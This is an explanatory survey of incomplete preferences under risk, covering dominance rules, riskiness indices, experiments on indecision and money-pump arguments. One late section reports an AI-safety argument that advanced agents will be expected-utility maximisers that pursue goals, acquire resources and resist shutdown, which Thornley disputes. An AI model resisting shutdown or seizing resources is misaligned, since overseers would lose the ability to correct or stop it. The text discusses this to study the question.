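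Both Maccheroni's rule and the cautious one are convex, meaning a random mixture of two gambles is never worse than the worse of the two. Quah and Tang show how to test whether recorded preferences have any convex completion. In such a completion, every mixture of options from a finite menu must be at least as good as the menu's worst option, and so must every gamble the agent weakly prefers to such a mixture. A convex completion is therefore impossible if the agent strictly prefers each option on the menu to at least one of these gambles, because the worst option would then be better than something at least as good as itself. For example, no convex completion exists if an agent strictly prefers both A and B to a coin toss between them. Quah and Tang prove that if no finite menu rules out a convex completion in this way, one exists.

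### Leaving out extreme attitudes

Another way to rank more pairs is to require agreement from fewer agents. This can rank pairs on which only agents with very unusual preferences disagree with the rest, but it does not usually produce a complete ranking. Laudagé and Liebrich trace the approach to Jack Meyer's 1977 work and to Leshno and Levy's 2002 paper, which introduced "almost" stochastic dominance.

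Almost first-order dominance leaves out agents whose marginal utility varies too much. In the comparison of A and B, the area between the distribution functions is 15 where A is ahead and 25 where B is ahead. The second area is 5/3 of the first, so B is at least as good for every agent whose marginal utility at one payoff is never more than 5/3 times its marginal utility at another. In Leshno and Levy's example, a sure dollar against a 99 per cent chance of a million, the corresponding factor is about 99 million, so the rule can rank the lottery higher while leaving out almost no agents.

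Fractional dominance, as Alfred Müller and colleagues defined it in 2017, covers the range between first-order and second-order dominance. It includes all risk-averse agents and some who like risk a little, because it lets marginal utility rise with money by up to a fixed factor. For example, 55 for sure is ahead of D by an area of 17.5 and then behind by 12.5, so it dominates D if the factor is at most 1.4. First-order dominance does not rank this pair. But fractional dominance ranks no pair that second-order dominance leaves unranked, so it cannot rank A and B.

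Meyer's method compares risk aversion directly. It requires agreement only from agents at least as risk averse as some threshold utility function v. Each of these agents has a utility function that is an increasing, concave transformation of v, which gives a simple test:

$$X \text{ dominates } Y \iff v(X) \text{ second-order dominates } v(Y)$$

With the threshold v(x) = −e^(−cx), A dominates B when c exceeds about 0.013. When c exceeds about 0.0185, C also dominates B, and the rule ranks all four gambles in the order A, C, B, D.

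| Rule | Agents who must agree | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost first-order dominance | Marginal utility varies by no more than a fixed factor | B ranks higher if the factor is at most 5/3 |
| Fractional dominance | Marginal utility rises with money by no more than a fixed factor | Unranked |
| Second-order dominance | All risk-averse agents | Unranked |
| Meyer's dominance | At least as risk averse as the threshold | A ranks higher if the threshold agent finds it at least as good |

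Almost dominance and Meyer's dominance can thus rank the same pair in opposite orders, because they exclude different agents. Neither rule contradicts the preferences of an agent whose agreement it requires. But with c = 0.02, Meyer's rule ranks A above B even though the agent with square-root utility, who is outside the class, prefers B. Second-order dominance omitted that preference but did not contradict it, since it left the pair unranked.

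A ranking that covers all four gambles can still leave other pairs unranked. With c = 0.02, B is unranked against every sure payment between 20 and about 45.46, compared with 20 to 60 under second-order dominance. The range still starts at 20 because the class has no upper limit on risk aversion. Adding one would raise the bottom of the range, but the range would disappear only if the upper and lower limits coincided, leaving a single utility function.

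Laudagé and Liebrich therefore look for complete risk measures that are consistent with these rankings. The more pairs a partial ranking orders, the fewer complete criteria are consistent with it. Expected shortfall is consistent with second-order dominance, but when calculated over the worst three-quarters of cases it ranks B above C, contrary to Meyer's rule with c = 0.02. Laudagé and Liebrich prove that suitable measures exist for exponential thresholds. However, if the threshold's risk aversion grows without limit, the only suitable measure is the worst case.

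### Two complete rankings by riskiness

Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, obtains complete rankings from dominance without choosing one agent's utility function. He compares two gambles by which one agents are more inclined to reject, rather than by which one an agent prefers.

Gambles here are changes to existing wealth. Each must have a positive mean, some chance of a loss and finitely many payoffs. An example is a coin toss that gains 120 or loses 100. An agent with utility function u and wealth w accepts a gamble g if

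$$E[u(w+g)] > u(w)$$

and otherwise rejects it. Hart first defines "acceptance dominance", under which g dominates h if every risk-averse agent who rejects g at some level of wealth also rejects h at that level. This ranks more pairs than second-order dominance. Any gamble acceptance-dominates a doubled version of itself, for example, although the doubled version has the higher mean.

But many pairs remain unranked. Hart compares an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 with a gamble that gains 50 with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses 20. An agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 21 accepts only the first, while an agent with utility −1/x and a wealth of 39 accepts only the second.

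Hart then counts a rejection only if it holds across a whole range of cases, which can be done in two ways:

- **Wealth-uniform dominance:** every agent who rejects g at all levels of wealth also rejects h at all levels.
- **Utility-uniform dominance:** at every level of wealth where all agents reject g, they all reject h too.

Both definitions cover only agents with "regular" utility functions. These agents are risk averse, and for every gamble, there is some level of wealth at which they reject it. They become no less willing to accept a given gamble as they get richer, and no more willing when the gamble and their wealth grow in the same proportion. Logarithmic utility is regular, but square-root utility is not, because an agent with it always accepts an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 1.

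Hart proves that both rankings are complete. For utility-uniform dominance, the reason is that the logarithm is the least risk averse of the regular functions. All regular agents therefore reject a gamble at a given wealth exactly when the agent with logarithmic utility does. For the gamble of +120 or −100, that agent accepts if

$$(w+120)(w-100) > w^2$$

which simplifies to w > 600. So all regular agents reject the gamble at any wealth up to 600, and at least one accepts it at any higher wealth. Every gamble has a cut-off like this, and any two cut-offs are comparable. The cut-off is the measure of riskiness that Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, had proposed as the wealth below which accepting a gamble becomes risky. In general it is the number R that solves

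$$E\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{g}{R}\right)\right] = 0$$

For wealth-uniform dominance, the cut-off is a level of risk aversion. A regular agent rejects a gamble at every level of wealth exactly when its index of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, never falls below the number α that solves

$$E\big[e^{-\alpha g}\big] = 1$$

For +120 or −100, α is about 0.00166. Its reciprocal, about 601.7, is the index that Aumann and Serrano (2007) derived from two axioms in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*. The first requires that multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the riskiness by the same number. The second requires that if one agent accepts a gamble, any less risk-averse agent accepts every less risky gamble. "Less risk-averse" is meant here in a strong sense that compares the agents across all levels of wealth.

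The Aumann–Serrano index and the Foster–Hart measure nearly agree on the gamble +120 or −100, but they can rank gambles in opposite orders. A gamble that loses 1,000 with a one-in-1,000 chance and otherwise gains 100 has an Aumann–Serrano index of about 163, which makes it much less risky than +120 or −100. Its Foster–Hart measure is about 1,000, which makes it riskier. The Foster–Hart measure is never below the largest possible loss, however unlikely, because an agent with logarithmic utility will not risk losing everything. Hart notes that the two rankings become more alike as the gambles become riskier.

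### What the riskiness rankings leave out

Gambles A to D cannot lose money, so they fall outside Hart's domain. Aumann and Serrano extend their index by assigning 0 to gambles without losses and infinity to gambles whose mean is zero or negative, so all four gambles tie at 0. The Foster–Hart measure has a similar limit, because its equation has no solution for many continuous distributions. For a gamble equally likely to pay any amount from −100 to 200, the natural extension of the measure is the largest loss, 100.

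The four gambles become comparable if the agent has to pay for them. The table gives each gamble's riskiness after subtracting a price of 45 or 48 from its payoffs.

| Price and measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, Foster–Hart | 0 | 45.8 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| 45, Aumann–Serrano | 0 | 48.1 | 38.3 | 88.3 |
| 48, Foster–Hart | 0 | 60.7 | 99 | 224 |
| 48, Aumann–Serrano | 0 | 62.6 | 99.3 | 224.3 |

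C is less risky than B at a price of 45 but riskier at 48, because the higher price removes most of C's expected profit. So each ranking is complete for changes in wealth from a given starting point, but neither gives a single order for the four gambles themselves.

An agent may prefer the riskier of two gambles. Aumann and Serrano compare an even chance of losing 3 or gaining 5 with a gamble that loses 1 with probability 7/8 and otherwise gains 15. Both have a mean of 1, but the second is riskier by the index, at 9.2 against 7.7 for the first. A sufficiently risk-averse agent still prefers the second because its possible loss is smaller. Some risk-averse agents accept the second and reject the first.

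The index also ignores how likely the agent is to play at all. A one per cent chance of playing the gamble of +120 or −100, with no change otherwise, has the same riskiness as playing it for certain. An agent who would accept the gamble strictly prefers to play for certain, so using either measure as a preference would create a tie where the agent has none. Aumann and Serrano describe their index as a summary for investors to use alongside other facts, such as the mean and the largest possible loss, and that use does not require it to match anyone's preferences.

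### Dominance in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by the rewards that follow, so the system needs a rule for when dominance leaves actions unranked. Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the distribution of total reward for each action and select the action that second-order dominates the others. If no action does, their method chooses at random among the competing actions. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, point out that a partial ranking may have no best option for a learning algorithm to find. They measure the degree of dominance between two options by the largest gap between their dominance curves, and use it to search for an option that no other dominates. Parmas and colleagues avoid unranked pairs by training on a single score that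 weights results by rank. The designer sets the weights, and so decides in advance how the system will trade a better average against worse bad outcomes.

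## Experiments on whether people can rank all gambles

It is hard to test whether people can rank all gambles, because most experiments make them choose, and an undecided person's choice looks like any other. Experimenters can add "I don't know" as an answer, but they must then decide what a person who gives it receives. If a coin toss decides what they receive, people may give that answer because they like the coin toss. If the answer doesn't affect what they receive, they have little reason to think about it. Researchers have tried letting people skip questions, charging them to postpone a choice, and letting them mix two options at random, with widely differing results.

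### Skipping the question

Nielsen and Rigotti ran an online experiment with over 1,300 subjects, 639 of them in the main sample. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it was not. Subjects compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, one paying $9 or $11 and the other $14 or $2. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they did not know.

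A program estimated each subject's preferences from their answers to these questions and used the estimate to select a gamble for them, rather than giving them the gambles they had picked. The program ignored every "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to give that answer if a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

In the main sample, 39 per cent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but this answer was given in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 questions on average. Subjects seem to have distinguished not knowing from a tie. When the experiment paired a gamble with itself, 93 per cent reported a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. Subjects also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs, and indecision between gambles whose payoffs were further apart.

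Some of these subjects may have been unsure how likely a verb was, rather than how much risk they wanted to take. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore repeated the experiment with about 300 new subjects and told them the probability, which was one third or one half. Of these subjects, 37 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, almost the same share as before. Subjects who were sure of the probability gave this answer in 2 to 3 per cent of comparisons. Unclear probabilities therefore cannot explain most of the indecision in this experiment.

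Another 200 subjects faced gambles with some payoffs hidden behind symbols. About half could not rank two gambles whose payoffs were arithmetic expressions containing unknown amounts, and 76 per cent said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that the main experiment understates how much indecision more complicated choices would produce. But these subjects did not know all the payoffs. Their answers are a useful check that people will say "I don't know" when they have a good reason to, but they do not show that people have more trouble ranking complicated gambles whose payoffs they know.

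The incentives to answer truthfully were weak, because only one subject in ten received a bonus based on the decisions and subjects knew little about how the program worked. Subjects lost almost nothing by guessing when undecided or by skipping when they had a slight preference. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that subjects who preferred a random mixture to either gamble had no way to teach the program this. In the method's defence, two programs with different incentives produced similar answers. Of the subjects who never said "I don't know", 91 per cent explained that they had always preferred one of the gambles.

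### When people change their answers

The same subjects also compared every pair without the options of indifference and "I don't know", and could receive the gamble they chose. Where they had earlier stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call these reversals "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. By this measure, 95 per cent of subjects had incomplete preferences, or 98 per cent when those who had said "I don't know" are included. Subjects tended to reverse more often on pairs where more of the others had said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles.

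The 98 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences, because it counts anyone who reversed even once. Suppose everyone had complete preferences but made a mistake on 5 per cent of questions. Each pair gives two chances for a mistake, so over 45 pairs about 99 per cent of people would reverse at least once. Mistakes did seem to be common. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word of the day was, subjects ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time. The correlations do not show whether reversals come from incomplete preferences or mistakes either, since a pair that makes some people hesitate may well lead others to make mistakes. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data cannot separate hidden indecision from random variation in choice.

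Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, at a rate of 4.0 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the strict preferences that subjects stated when they could decline to choose. Indecision explains only part of this difference. Of the violations under forced choice, 29 per cent involved a pair that the subject had called tied or unranked, but so did 22 per cent of the choices that satisfied transitivity.

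Ties and learning can produce reversals too. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*) asked 308 subjects in Britain and Germany to choose from the same 15 menus of gambles five times. For 26 per cent of subjects, all 75 decisions fitted one complete and transitive ranking. More than half of these subjects had changed some of their choices, and fitted a ranking only because Dohmen and Gerasimou counted the changes as ties.

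Other subjects became more consistent with practice, although they received no feedback. The share whose choices within a round fitted a strict ranking rose from 34 per cent in the first round to 57.5 per cent in the last. At the end, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked subjects about pairs where their first and last choices differed. In 71 per cent of cases the subject preferred the gamble chosen last, and in 3.5 per cent the subject did not know. Many reversals therefore look like changes of mind that ended in a preference.

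### Paying to postpone a choice

Subjects in this experiment could also put off choosing from any menu. If the experimenters later drew that menu for payment, the subject had to choose then and lost 50 pence or 50 cents. A subject who was indifferent between the options had no reason to risk this fee.

About 27 per cent of subjects postponed at least one decision, but postponements made up only 486 of 23,100 decisions, or 2 per cent. In each round, 15 or 16 per cent of subjects postponed something, and this share did not fall as their other choices became faster and more consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou see this as support for what Sen called assertive incompleteness, which remains after a person has finished reasoning. The evidence for that is thin, because subjects received no new information or advice, so it shows only that repetition did not remove their reluctance to choose.

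Just over half of the postponements concerned two pairs, neither of which second-order dominance can rank. The gambles in the first pair were:

- a 30 per cent chance of 10 and a 45 per cent chance of 20, otherwise nothing;
- a 40 per cent chance of 9 and a 35 per cent chance of 24, otherwise nothing.

The second pair was the same except that every chance of winning was half as large. If preferences satisfy independence, anyone who can rank one pair can rank the other. Yet subjects postponed choosing from the first pair 59 times and from the second 192 times. Incomplete preferences can explain this difference only if they also violate independence. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the second pair's awkward probabilities, such as 22.5 per cent, and its lower payoffs made the gambles less worth the effort of comparing. So some people who postpone may be avoiding that effort and could rank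 the gambles if they tried.

### Mixing a gamble with a sure payment

Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, let subjects leave a choice partly to chance. Their main question compared a lottery paying 20 dollars or nothing with equal chance to each of 19 sure payments from 0 to 20 dollars. For each payment, the subject chose the probability of getting the lottery instead of the payment, in steps of 10 per cent. Expected utility allows a probability strictly between 0 and 100 per cent for at most one payment, because a mixture is never better than both of its parts and the lottery can be exactly as good as only one of the payments.

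Of the 148 subjects in the analysis, 72 per cent mixed in more than one row. On average, these subjects mixed for all payments between 5.30 and 11.90 dollars. Another figure covers all three lists each subject saw: 21 per cent never mixed in more than one row of any list. Each row improves the sure payment slightly, so the list works like a small-improvement test. Indifference at a single payment cannot explain mixing in many rows.

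The range of certainty equivalents, from 5.30 to 11.90, is wide. If the payoff is everything the agent will own and utility has the form x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), the lower end corresponds to a ρ of about 0.48, which means risk aversion and a utility function close to the square root. The upper end corresponds to a ρ of about −0.34, which means seeking risk. If the whole range reflected indecision, the average subject who mixed would be unsure even whether to avoid risk or seek it.

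Incomplete preferences allow people to choose a mixture of two gambles but do not predict that they will. If an agent cannot rank A and B because her two utility functions disagree about them, she also cannot rank either gamble against a mixture of the two, so her preferences permit any of the three choices. To infer indecision from mixing, one must also assume that undecided people like to leave the decision to chance.

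Complete preferences can also favour mixing, which economists often call hedging. Agranov and Ortoleva give an example using a rule that transforms probabilities, as Yaari's dual theory does. Let g turn chances of ¼, ½ and ¾ into 0.3, ⅓ and ½. A coin toss between 9 and 0 is then worth 9 × ⅓ = 3, so it ties with a sure 3. If a second coin decides between the toss and the sure 3, the result is a ¼ chance of 9, a ½ chance of 3 and a ¼ chance of nothing. Its value is

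$$3 \times g(\tfrac34) + 6 \times g(\tfrac14) = 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3$$

This agent strictly prefers the mixture and can rank every gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva think the taste for mixing would have to be strong to explain their results, because people generally dislike lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. They also find that forced choices tend to fall near the cautious end of the range where subjects mixed most evenly, as a cautious completion of incomplete preferences would produce.

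Random error is a less likely explanation, because 85 per cent of the subjects who mixed in several rows never raised the lottery's chance as the sure payment increased, and careless answers would not be so orderly. Subjects may also have chosen middle values because they were given a scale from 0 to 10, and this is harder to rule out. Agranov and Ortoleva reply that subjects who only wanted to please the experimenters could have done so with a few mixtures.

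In an experiment reported in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), subjects chose between a sure 7.50 euros and a gamble on 15 euros, whose chance of winning varied in steps of 5 per cent. They could also choose "I am indifferent", which let a fair coin decide. Of the 40 subjects in the analysis, 90 per cent chose this third option at most once. In the closest comparable figure from Agranov and Ortoleva, 37 per cent of subjects picked an exactly even mixture in more than one row. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that wording like "I am indifferent", or the lack of any other mixture, discourages people from randomising. If so, the amount of apparent indecision depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the option.

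### How imprecise attitudes to risk are

Across these experiments with known probabilities, the share of people who seem undecided at least once, or in more than one row of a list, ranges from 10 to 72 per cent. Earlier work varies even more. Nielsen and Rigotti report that about 10 per cent of subjects showed indecision in experiments from the 1980s by Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Tanios Said. The figure was 87 per cent in a 2015 study by Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer, whose subjects could mark rows of a list as ones they were unsure about without penalty.

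The better-supported conclusion is that a sizeable minority of people will decline to rank some pairs of simple gambles, or risk a fee to put off the choice, even when they know every payoff and probability. On average, these people do so in fewer than one in ten of their choices. That share depends on which choices the experimenters offered, and people may have gaps in their preferences that they are unaware of. The wide ranges of mixing suggest much greater imprecision only if mixing is a sign of indecision.

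There is also little direct evidence that undecided people compare gambles by agreement across a set of utility functions. Nielsen and Rigotti tested one prediction of models that assume they do. If a subject cannot rank a gamble against the reference gamble, no gamble that pays more than the unranked one in every case should rank below the reference, and none that pays less in every case should rank above it. Subjects' strict preferences agreed with the first part 87 per cent of the time and with the second 78 per cent. But the figures were 89 and 79 per cent for gambles that subjects had called tied with the reference, so the test does not distinguish a set of utility functions from a single function with some error.

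### Unclear probabilities

People can also be undecided because they do not know the odds, even if their attitude to risk is exact. In another of Cettolin and Riedl's experiments, the alternative to the gamble with known odds was a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. Forty-eight per cent of subjects chose the coin toss more than once, compared with 10 per cent when the alternative was a sure payment. The difference is large, although the samples were small, with 35 subjects in this analysis.

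The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds a task to separate indecision from a taste for randomising. Of the subjects whose choices did not fit the usual models of complete preferences, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions.

Halevy and colleagues tested the hedging explanation more directly. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. Every winning bet paid 30 Canadian dollars, so attitudes to risk could not make the bets hard to compare. For each shape, subjects stated which known chances of winning they would take in place of the bet. They could also give a range of chances for which a coin toss would decide between the bet and the known chance. In a separate question, they could bet on either shape or on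 any mixture of the two bets.

Suppose a subject gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for each shape. The subject turns down a 55 per cent chance of the prize in favour of a coin toss between that chance and a bet on the left shape, and does the same when the bet is on the right shape. If preferences are complete, each coin toss must be at least as good as the 55 per cent chance. If the subject also likes to hedge, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good too. Half of this mixture is the 55 per cent chance. The other half is an equal mix of bets on left and right, which wins half the time whichever shape is larger. The mixture therefore gives a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize, which cannot be as good as 55 per cent. An undecided subject avoids the contradiction, because choosing the coin toss does not imply that it is at least as good as the alternative.

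Subjects mixed the two bets in 1,643 of 2,616 rounds. In 32 per cent of these, their answers fitted indifference, with each shape equally likely to be larger. Another 38 per cent fitted complete preferences with a taste for hedging. The remaining 30 per cent, about 19 per cent of all rounds, did not fit even this broad class. Halevy and colleagues regard the 30 per cent as a lower bound on incompleteness, since undecided people can also give answers that fit complete preferences.

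Subjects probably made mistakes in some of these rounds. Only 114 of the 218 answered correctly in all three rounds that had an obvious right answer. But the share of rounds that fitted neither explanation was still 26 per cent among those 114 subjects, counting only the other nine rounds.

Subjects also had more trouble when they had to combine two measurements. They picked the larger of two squares about as often as the larger of two rectangles with nearly the same areas (58 and 55 per cent of the time). But they gave a range instead of a single chance in 54 per cent of rounds with the rectangles, compared with 32 per cent with the squares.

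## Arguments over whether rationality requires completeness

Some people decline to rank simple gambles even when they know all the payoffs and probabilities. The founders of expected-utility theory were unsure whether this is a mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two options is better nor call them equally desirable. Aumann went further in 1962, calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose.

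In one of Aumann's examples, which *Money-Pump Arguments* retells, a person chooses between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives either coffee or tea. The person prefers the cocoa if coffee is likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely. For a range of chances in the middle, the person may have no ranking, and there need not be an exact chance of coffee at which the two options tie.

Aumann also asked whether rationality could require definite comparisons between all possible lotteries. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so people can have complete preferences without having considered every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This reply addresses the number of comparisons, but not the case of the cocoa drinker, who has compared the two options and still cannot rank them.

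Gustafsson's defence of the other axioms also depends on completeness. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* points out that the small-improvement test takes transitivity for granted. Someone who uses the test to reject completeness therefore needs a reason other than Gustafsson's to trust transitivity.

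### Two trades that end in a loss

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose the torn agent, who prefers one gamble to another only when it has higher expected utility under both the square-root and logarithmic functions, holds A, which pays a sure 50. The agent knows that someone will offer B for A, and then a sure 49 for B. The agent prefers 50 to 49 but cannot rank B against either. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but an agent who accepts both has swapped 50 for 49. Gustafsson credits this set-up to Chang (1997).

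This money pump is a poor way to make money, because an agent torn between A and B can refuse the second trade, leaving the other party with A instead of B. But an agent that accepts both trades has paid for A, which it could have kept for free. Gustafsson assumes that this is irrational and asks which of the two choices was the mistake.

Gustafsson argues that if an agent trades 50 for B and then B for 49, the second trade cannot be the mistake. By then the 50 is a sunk cost, and the agent does not prefer B to 49. So if the agent accepts both trades, the mistake was the first one. But whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first trade was a mistake even for an agent who goes on to keep B. Gustafsson generalises this into a rule of precaution: an agent should not turn down an option if doing so could leave it with something worse and could not lead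 to anything better.

An agent who follows this rule keeps its 50 when offered the two trades, but the rule makes it vulnerable to a longer series of offers.

### Four offers that force the loss

Let B⁻ be B with both payoffs lowered by 1, so that it pays 19 or 99. The agent starts with A and knows in advance that it will receive these offers, in this order:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
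|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 for sure | Offer 2 |
| 2 | 48 for sure | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | A, which is 50 for sure |

The agent works out what to do by starting from the last offer and reasoning back to the first.

- **Offer 4.** The certainty equivalent of B⁻ is 51.19 under the square root and 43.37 under the logarithm. The agent cannot rank it against 50 and might take either.
- **Offer 3.** Declining B could leave the agent with B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. By the rule of precaution, the agent accepts B.
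- **Offer 2.** The agent now expects to get B if it declines 48. It cannot rank the two, so it might accept or decline.
- **Offer 1.** Declining 49 could leave the agent with 48, and could not lead to anything better than 49, because the agent does not prefer B to 49. So the agent accepts 49.

The agent ends up with 49, although it could have kept 50 by declining every offer. This time the exploiter does not need luck, because the agent's preferences and the rule of precaution require it to accept the first offer. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme can make the loss arbitrarily large, provided that small payments do not close the gap in the agent's preferences.

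Neither of the torn agent's two attitudes to risk would cause this loss by itself. An agent with square-root utility accepts B but declines 49 and 48. An agent with logarithmic utility declines all four offers and keeps 50.

The argument needs several premises, and someone who thinks incomplete preferences are rational has to reject at least one. The main ones are these:

| Premise | What follows from rejecting it |
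|---|---|
| Rational preferences never force a fully informed agent to pay for what it could keep for free | An avoidable loss that the agent foresees need not reflect badly on its preferences |
| If a pair stays unranked when one option gets slightly worse, it also stays unranked when the other does | Some unranked pairs tolerate small losses on one side only |
| If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the series is irrational | An agent can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it |
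| Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later | Tomorrow's choice can make today's choice irrational |
| Only the options that remain available matter to what is rational now | An option the agent has already turned down can make one of the remaining options irrational |
| Agents can predict their own later choices, at least at points they reach without irrational choices | Even a rational agent cannot rely on its own foresight |

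The premise about small losses on both sides is hard to reject if an agent's preferences are represented by a set of continuous utility functions. If one function ranks A strictly above B and another ranks B strictly above A, a small enough loss to either option changes neither ranking. The premises about time are more open to dispute. Gustafsson himself argued in 2016 that a later choice could make an earlier one irrational, but he now thinks this is implausible. He also objects that a requirement on whole series of choices would be useless if it never ruled out any particular choice, since nobody can make a series of choices all at once.

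### Refusing anything worse than a past option

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, answers the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. An agent that follows this policy can still swap A for B, but will not then swap B for 49, because it has turned down 50.

The policy also handles the four offers. An agent who follows it will not accept 48 after declining 49, or B⁻ after declining B. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, neither of which is worse than 49, so the agent has no reason to pay.

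The policy works even where precaution cannot. In another money pump that Gustafsson discusses, the agent first chooses between two menus, one containing B and A⁻ and the other containing A and B⁻. Either menu could leave the agent with a worse version of an option on the other. Under the policy, the agent takes B from the first menu or A from the second.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Following the policy would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice between two options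 worse than X would have taken X.

The proof does not cover cases where chance events occur between choices, and the policy needs amending for them. Suppose the agent turns down a sure 52 for B, the coin lands badly and leaves the agent with 20, and someone then offers to exchange the 20 for 40. Both amounts are worse than 52, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both keeping the 20 and accepting the 40. The natural fix is to compare whole plans as they looked before the coin toss.

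Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it comes to prefer something else. His objection concerns the last of the four offers, where an agent who planned to keep A has to choose between A and B⁻. The agent originally ruled out B⁻ only because it was worse than B, and B is no longer available, so it is hard to see why taking B⁻ would now be irrational. If rationality requires following the policy, someone who has turned down B must take A, while someone with the same preferences and the same two options who has not turned down B may take either.

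This is a real drawback, but Gustafsson's view has one too. An agent may be certain that it would choose A at the last offer, and nothing prevents it from doing so. Under the rule of precaution, it must still pay 1 to avoid facing that offer. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about the agent's confidence in arguing for the rule. That is true, but it means the agent must pay for protection against something it controls and is sure it will not do.

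### Must advanced artificial agents have complete preferences?

Thornley's main target is an argument about artificial agents that is common in AI safety research:

1. According to certain "coherence theorems", an agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a plan that is worse for it than some other available plan.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose such plans.
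3. So they will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

People who make this argument often also infer that these agents will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist shutdown.

According to Thornley, no theorem supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to four axioms, and Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, but neither mentions losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern plans that are worse than others, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

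Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and their conclusions depend on premises that an artificial agent might not satisfy. An agent can avoid every money pump for completeness, without acting against its preferences, by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it turned down earlier. Thornley concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced agents to have complete preferences.

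Gustafsson's objection to such policies has less force against a prediction of what artificial agents will do, because he argues only that abandoning the policy would not be irrational. Even his principles permit an agent choosing between A and B⁻ to take A every time. Advanced agents have a reason to do so if they avoid needless losses, as the second step of the argument assumes.

A more serious objection is that the policy makes the agent's preferences complete in practice. Suppose an agent turns down a sure 52 for B. It will then never swap B for a smaller sure payment, even though it previously could not rank B against those above about 44.72. Someone who sees only its later choices would say that it prefers B. On this view, there is little difference between resolving to always choose B over a sure 49 and coming to prefer B to it.

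How many unranked pairs the policy settles depends on the agent's history, because it settles a pair only after the agent has turned down something better than one of the two options. Settling every pair could take a very long time or never happen. The results would also depend on the order of the offers. An agent that happened to turn down 52 for B would act more like the agent with square-root utility, while one that turned down B for 45 would not have committed itself to either B or a sure 50. So even if artificial agents become more like expected-utility maximisers as they make choices, their initial preferences may not determine which utility function they end up with.

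Thornley's argument shows that advanced agents could keep incomplete preferences without losing out as a result, but not that training would produce agents with such preferences or with the policy that protects them from losses.

### The hidden dollar

Another group of arguments needs no series of trades, only a single choice between gambles whose prizes the agent cannot rank. The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced the best-known case in 2010, in a paper called *Take the Sugar*. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate it with a person who cannot rank a career as a lawyer against a career as a poet, even if either one pays a dollar more. A fair coin decides which career the person gets:

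| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, plus a dollar | Lawyer, plus a dollar |

The sweetened gamble gives the same chance of each career as the plain one, with an extra dollar, so it stochastically dominates the plain one when prizes are ranked by the person's own preferences instead of by amounts of money. But if the coin lands heads, the person will not prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer, and if it lands tails, the person will not prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. According to a principle called statewise maximality, it is reasonable not to prefer the sweetened gamble if the person will not prefer its result however the coin lands.

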